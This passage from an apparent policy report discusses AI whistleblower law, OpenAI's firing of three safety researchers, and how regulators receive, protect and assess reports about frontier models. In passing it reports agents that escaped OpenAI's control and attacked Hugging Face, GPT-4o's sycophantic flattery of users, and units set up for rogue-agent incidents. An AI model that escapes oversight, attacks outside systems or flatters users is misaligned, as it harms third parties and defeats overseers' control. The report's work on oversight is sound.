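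| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, security vulnerabilities and violations of federal law | Pending in the Senate |

SB 53 protects safety staff who report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law's threshold for catastrophic risk is too high. Covering only safety staff may matter as much, since an engineer on another team could be the first to notice a problem. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer only for reporting illegal conduct.

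The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, authorities normally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act, or if the danger is imminent. But the directive would probably give little practical protection to an engineer whose contract and job are in San Francisco.

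Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would let employees complain to the Labor Department and then sue for reinstatement and double back pay, and they could not sign these rights away, according to Whistleblower Network News. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending in early November. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill contains nearly identical language. The Senate had not begun debating the defence bill by early November, after a vote to start debate failed in July, according to MeriTalk. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would also protect whistleblowers, but Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that it would override state rules on AI development for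 three years. If it passed, Congress would need to make sure that employees kept SB 53's protections until the federal ones were working.

Grassley's bill offers no rewards, and copying the SEC's percentage would not help much. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked. A fixed payment would work better, as would a rule barring companies from canceling the equity of someone who reports to the government.

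### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI began investigating a leak about a technique in its Astra model. Security staff asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators identified the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang about a week later.

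Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company long before to remove that access. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

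OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to the same article. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The company gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

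Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The company may have had a good reason that it cannot publish, or it may have used its secrecy rules against people it found inconvenient. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees, and Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. An embedded assessor learns less if staff avoid discussing their work.

Clear rules would help both sides. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this through its agreement with METR, under which employees should share information except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. California could also add approved evaluators to the people who may receive a protected report under SB 53, which does not currently list them.

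### What outsiders can see without help

Victims sometimes find out before the company does. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state had also subpoenaed OpenAI, and it complains that the company answered with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and will keep sharing information with the attorney general.

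**Power use** is hard to hide at a large site. In 2025 campaigners photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis with a thermal camera and found at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permission to run 15. Power use also gives a rough upper limit on computation. At 40 megawatts per 29,000 H100 chips, a 400-megawatt site could complete 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. But power use does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer can spread training over several sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data transfers that distributed training needs, though a skilled adversary might disguise them.

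Chip sales leave records, but these can be misleading. Lau and colleagues report that none of the chips the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May. Other chips may have reached China without approval. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department. The government restricted exports to Megaspeed only in November 2026, after newspapers had reported on the company's links to Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

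Researchers' movements could also expose a secret project. Barnett points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit many of the best without anyone noticing. Their disappearance from conferences and journals could be as revealing as the missing fission papers were to Flerov in 1942. It would be less informative for researchers at companies that already publish little.

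Released models are the easiest to examine. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users quickly complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its formal tests had looked good, although some of its testers had felt that something was off. An agent that a company uses only internally has no customers to complain about it, so the first warning has to come from an employee, an assessor or the owner of a system the agent has broken into.

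## What happens to information after the state receives it

Reports, tips and inspectors' findings all end up in a government office. A firm will disclose as little as it can if it expects its rivals, its opponents in court or a spy agency to read what it submits. It may say much more to an office it trusts, but the information is useful only if the officials there can understand it.

### Trade secrets in government files

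The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request records from an American federal agency, which can refuse if an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that came from outside the government, but the act does not define "confidential". For decades appeals courts limited the word to information whose release would probably do substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position or would make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, according to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*.

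The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association successfully fought in court to keep the figures secret. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

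Justice Breyer, writing for three of the nine justices, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that the public would lose a way to examine dealings between officials and companies whenever both preferred secrecy. The majority answered that firms may need assurances before they give the government vital information.

AI developers keep their unpublished test results private, and a government tester that promises to do the same can probably refuse to release them. The promise makes developers more willing to share, but it also lets both sides hide an embarrassing result. A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act provides some check. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York held that the amendment requires an agency relying on Exemption 4 to also foresee harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests.

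Some laws protect information more strongly than Exemption 4 does. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the AI reports of 2024, makes it a crime for officials to disclose information that a firm asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that national defence requires disclosure. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, but from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of them without the developers' names.

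### Secrecy claims that nobody checks

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a chemical maker could mark most of what it sent the EPA as confidential without giving a reason, and the claim never expired. GAO reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained at least one confidentiality claim. Each year the EPA received about 1,500 notices and challenged about 14 claims. By 2010 the public inventory omitted the names of about 17,000 of its roughly 84,000 chemicals. The law also stopped the EPA from sharing confidential data with state officials, who were also responsible for protecting residents.

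Congress tightened the rules on confidentiality claims in 2016. Firms must now justify most claims when they make them, and claims generally lapse after ten years unless the firm renews them. The EPA must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. State officials and doctors can see confidential data when they need it.

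SB 53 copies part of this approach. A developer that removes trade secrets from a published safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But the law does not require any official to review a sample of these redactions, as the EPA must do with companies' confidentiality claims about chemicals.

### When disclosure takes property

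The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that this can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA pesticide research that it said had cost more than $23.6 million. The EPA could use the research when it judged rivals' products, and could release some of it to the public. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

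| Date of submission | What the law promised | Did disclosure take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise |
| From October 1978 | Notice that the EPA could use and release the data | No |

Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the terms and submitted the data to get permission to sell a pesticide. For data from the middle period, it could seek compensation but could not stop the EPA from releasing the data.

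Developers that shared test results with CAISI under a promise of secrecy are in a position similar to Monsanto's in the middle period. If Congress later ordered CAISI to publish those results, the developers might have a claim for compensation. A new AI law could largely avoid this problem by stating in advance what officials will publish.

Advance notice may not always be enough to make disclosure lawful. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state each brand's ingredients and allowed officials to publish them. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could trade for part of the crop. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* by writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A government that wanted to rely on *Monsanto*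 would have to persuade a court that a frontier model is comparable to a dangerous pesticide.

### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor refused to let a federal safety inspector into the back of his shop, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. Such a warrant is easy to get, because the agency doesn't have to suspect the firm of anything if it chose the firm under a neutral plan.

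The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, it must need to inspect without warrants, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion well enough to replace a warrant. In 2015 the Court said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and held that a hotel must have a chance to contest a demand for its guest register before complying.

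Frontier AI would have trouble qualifying as a closely regulated industry because few federal rules apply to it. Congress could probably make access a condition of a licence, as it does for reactors, but frontier developers do not need one. Without a licence, an AI law could let officials demand records if the developer gets a quick hearing before handing them over. That would work for transcripts and test results, but poorly for a resident inspector, who learns most from places and conversations that nobody listed in advance. Private assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic do not raise this problem because the companies consented to their access.

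### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let governments require businesses to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that make a company give an opinion.

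Two decisions from 2024 matter most for AI, because they come from the federal appeals court that covers California. In one, the court found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and similar content. California later agreed not to enforce those requirements. In the other, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, even though the businesses would have given these reports only to the state's attorney general, on request. Limiting reports to officials therefore doesn't avoid the constitutional question.

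SB 53 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their assessments of how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe. Such an assessment looks more like an opinion than a plain fact, such as a developer's training compute or the date on which it discovered a break-in. California could reply that both earlier laws concerned lawful speech by internet users, while SB 53 concerns dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. That seems a strong reply, though a lawsuit will probably test it. In December 2025 xAI challenged another California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law both compels speech and takes trade secrets.

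### Limits on use

Secrecy rules determine who can read a report. A *use limit* is a legal rule on what those readers may do with it. Suppose a report takes $5,000 of staff time to write, but carries a 5% chance that a regulator will use it to impose a $20 million fine. The expected cost of reporting is then

R = $5,000 + 0.05 × $20,000,000 = $1,005,000

and almost all of it comes from the possible fine. A use limit can remove most of that cost, as immunity does for pilots, but only if the firm believes the promise.

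In 2002, the United States promised to protect information that owners of power stations, pipelines and other critical infrastructure volunteer about their weaknesses. A company can ask the government to treat what it submits as *protected critical infrastructure information*. Officials may not release it under freedom of information laws, and regulators may not use it against the company. Nobody can use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, if the company submitted it in good faith. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. But a regulator who finds the same weakness independently can still act on it.

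CIRCIA, the cyber incident law that has yet to take effect, extends the idea to mandatory reports. Officials may not punish a company using information they learned only from its report. If the company fails to report and CISA subpoenas the information, CISA may pass it to regulators and prosecutors. A company is therefore better protected if it reports than if it waits for a subpoena, and an AI law could copy this rule directly.

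Legal limits on how the government can use information last only until the law changes. Federal law prohibited the Census Bureau from sharing individual answers, but Congress suspended the prohibition during the Second World War. In 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names of 79 people of Japanese descent in the Washington area. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer discovered this more than sixty years later. An AI company deciding what to tell the government has to consider how a future government might use the information.

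### China's 48-hour rule

China requires companies to report security flaws but sets weak limits on how the state can use the information. Since September 2021, a company that makes software, hardware or network equipment for the Chinese market has had to report security flaws in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Most companies need much longer to write and test a fix, so the ministry receives details of flaws that attackers can still exploit. The rule also bars researchers from disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

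In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software used. He reported it to the program's maintainer, an American foundation, as security researchers normally do. China's industry ministry complained that Alibaba had not told it promptly and suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces where the reports go. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares its data with China's national cyber response centre, and that organisations with access include part of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. The agency's hackers could use a reported flaw against foreign targets before the maker fixes it. The two researchers worked from public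 documents and websites, so they could show that the agency had access but not which flaws it had used.

In 2017 the American security firm Recorded Future had already found that a public database of flaws run by the same security service took unusually long to list flaws that hackers were exploiting. The delay could mean that the service was evaluating these flaws for its own use before warning the public.

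The rule probably gives the Chinese government valuable information quickly. But a foreign company that complies may be helping hackers attack its customers, and one that doesn't may lose access to the Chinese market.

### Flaws that the US government keeps

American agencies also find software flaws and sometimes keep them secret. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, whose rules the White House published in 2017, determines what happens to a flaw that is not yet publicly known:

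1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to the NSA, which runs the process.
2. Other agencies, including the Commerce and Treasury departments, have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. Agencies that disagree discuss how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying or law enforcement.
4. A board tries to reach consensus, and votes if it can't.
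5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year.

In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process, 10 of which it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret.

The NSA's handling of one Windows flaw shows the danger of waiting to disclose. The agency used a tool called EternalBlue to break into computers for about five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had taken the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and unknown hackers published the tool in April. In May, attackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

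The American process gives agencies that favour disclosure a formal say, which the Chinese rule does not appear to do. It also mostly covers flaws the government found itself, rather than flaws it forced companies to report. But the public has to trust a secret board run by the agency with the strongest interest in keeping flaws undisclosed.

### If AI reports go to intelligence agencies

American oversight of AI already relies heavily on intelligence and defence officials. The NSA decides which models the June order covers. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the Super Intelligence Force, and its other leaders include an under secretary of war, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

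These agencies have secure computers and staff who understand foreign hackers, so they are well placed to judge a model's cyber abilities. But a developer would have reasons to fear telling them what its models can do. An agency might keep a new jailbreak for its own operations instead of warning other developers, and the published rules on software flaws do not clearly cover weaknesses in AI models. If officials classified their assessment, the developer might be unable to discuss it with customers or its own foreign researchers. Anyone who stole a collection of such reports would learn the most dangerous abilities of every American model.

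Foreign customers might also leave. After Edward Snowden revealed NSA surveillance in 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The companies kept growing quickly, so the loss of trust may matter less than firms fear. But a foreign government or bank has more choice of suppliers if open models can do much of the same work.

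Britain's experience suggests that developers can still cooperate with a body that has close ties to intelligence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. American companies still give the institute early access to their models. It publishes some of its research and cannot block a release. An American law could similarly send capability reports to a civilian body first. It could let intelligence agencies see what they need for defence, but prohibit them from using a reported weakness in an attack before the developer has had time to fix it.

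### 4.6 million bank reports

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. They normally have 30 days to file and may not tell the customer, and the law protects them from lawsuits over the report. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau with roughly 300 employees. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023.

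An analyst who reads 20 reports a day for 220 days a year gets through 4,400, so reading them all would take

4,600,000 / 4,400 ≈ 1,045 analysts

FinCEN does not try. It keeps the reports in a database that investigators can search, and uses software to find patterns.

Investigators use bank reports more than the banking industry's figures show. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large banks, law enforcement followed up with the median bank on 4% of its reports, and the industry says most of the work of reporting is wasted. But investigators can also search the database without telling the bank, so a report that nobody reads when it arrives may still help a prosecutor who searches for a name three years later. GAO estimated in 2020 that 72% of investigators and other staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports, including routine reports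 on large cash transactions, in the previous few years.

Fines encourage banks to report too much. A bank that cares only about money will report a transaction when

q × F > k

where q is the chance that the transaction is criminal and the authorities will punish the bank for missing it, F is the fine, and k is the cost of filing. If the fine is $1 million and a report costs $100, the bank will report anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a fine. The economist Előd Takáts showed in 2011 that raising the fine can therefore leave the government knowing less, because it can no longer distinguish the bank's serious suspicions from its precautions. He proposed lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report.

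Officials have been trying to reduce the number of suspicious activity reports that banks file. In 2021 Congress told the Treasury to make the reports more useful and less burdensome. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators reminded banks that they do not have to document every decision not to file. Documenting those decisions had made it easier for staff to file a report than to explain why they hadn't. A badly written duty to report AI near misses could also produce too many reports, since a developer's agents may trigger thousands of harmless alarms a day.

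### The warnings about Madoff

The SEC had the opposite problem with Bernard Madoff. It received a few good warnings and did not recognise them. Madoff's New York investment business claimed steady profits in good years and bad, but he was paying old clients with new clients' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, according to its inspector general. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to copy Madoff's strategy and concluded that it could not produce the reported profits. In 2005 he sent the SEC a paper listing about 30 warning signs. One was that the strategy would have required more stock options than existed on the exchange where Madoff said he traded.

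The SEC investigated, but the staff on the case were mostly lawyers with little experience of this kind of fraud. They caught Madoff contradicting himself but did not pursue it. In May 2006 he gave them his account number at the clearing house that held his shares. He later told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught the following Monday. Nobody properly checked the account, which held less than $30 million of the relevant shares on dates when clients' statements showed billions.

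The SEC could have checked the account with one phone call or letter, but someone had to understand that this could settle the question. Having more people to read tips would not have helped much here. The SEC has since hired more people with market experience and set up a central office for tips.

### Who can judge a report on AI

AI agencies will probably receive reports more like Markopolos's than like a typical bank's. If ten developers each filed 12 substantial reports a year, and each report took three specialists three weeks to check, the agency would have 1,080 specialist-weeks of work a year. At 44 working weeks per person, that would require about 25 specialists, compared with more than 1,000 analysts for the bank reports. But specialists in AI deception or biological risk are much harder to find than people who can review bank forms.

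Technical staff are also expensive. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that each technical employee at CAISI would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Twenty-five of them would cost almost $9 million, close to CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million. Computing power adds to the cost. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

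| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million appropriation in 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget; a tender of about €9 million for outside help with AI safety |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not model testers |
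| Technical pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Ordinary federal scale reaches about $195,000 in Washington | Specialist contracts advertised in 2024 started at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand information and access from providers in the EU market |
| Power to fine developers | No | No | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

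The British staff and budget figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the additional money. The pay range comes from the institute's job advertisements, as copied by Jobs Radar, and the staff comparison with CAISI comes from Transformer.

At recent exchange rates, the top of the British pay range is close to the American federal limit, so pay alone does not explain the gap between the two institutes. Britain funds many more staff, and it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, whereas the AI Office's specialist contracts normally require EU citizenship. All three bodies pay far less than a frontier developer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI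 would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The AI Office has the strongest powers, but it gained them in August 2026 and they are too new to judge. UK AISI has the best record of finding weaknesses. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but outsiders cannot know, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments.

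CAISI has had other difficulties this year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He was removed because he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. During much of the crisis over Mythos, CAISI's staff were under an order to stop work and could not talk to other agencies, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer who says he is not speaking for OpenAI. Transformer's sources say instead that CAISI kept testing models but had little influence on the decisions about them.

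The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still had no permanent director in November, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on two unnamed former officials. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a technical finding is less useful if nobody outside the White House can tell whether it was changed for political reasons.

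In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the centre permanent and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, and IFP estimates that everything the administration has asked it to do would cost up to $84 million. More money would not by itself give the centre access to models or influence over decisions. Britain has tried to secure influence by connecting its institute to the centre of government. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI taskforce on security. October's budget added £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

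Other American agencies that would receive AI reports have problems too. CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 to 2,389 during 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. Although CISA is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, IFP says the agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

Skilled staff also need superiors who will act on what they find, as the slow response to Silicon Valley Bank's problems showed. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former Commerce Department officials said that the department's enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that received Nvidia chips, and that its leaders did nothing. CBS also reported that the department went a year without adding any company to its main export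 blacklist, which had not happened since 2008. The officials spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but the year without additions is on the public record.
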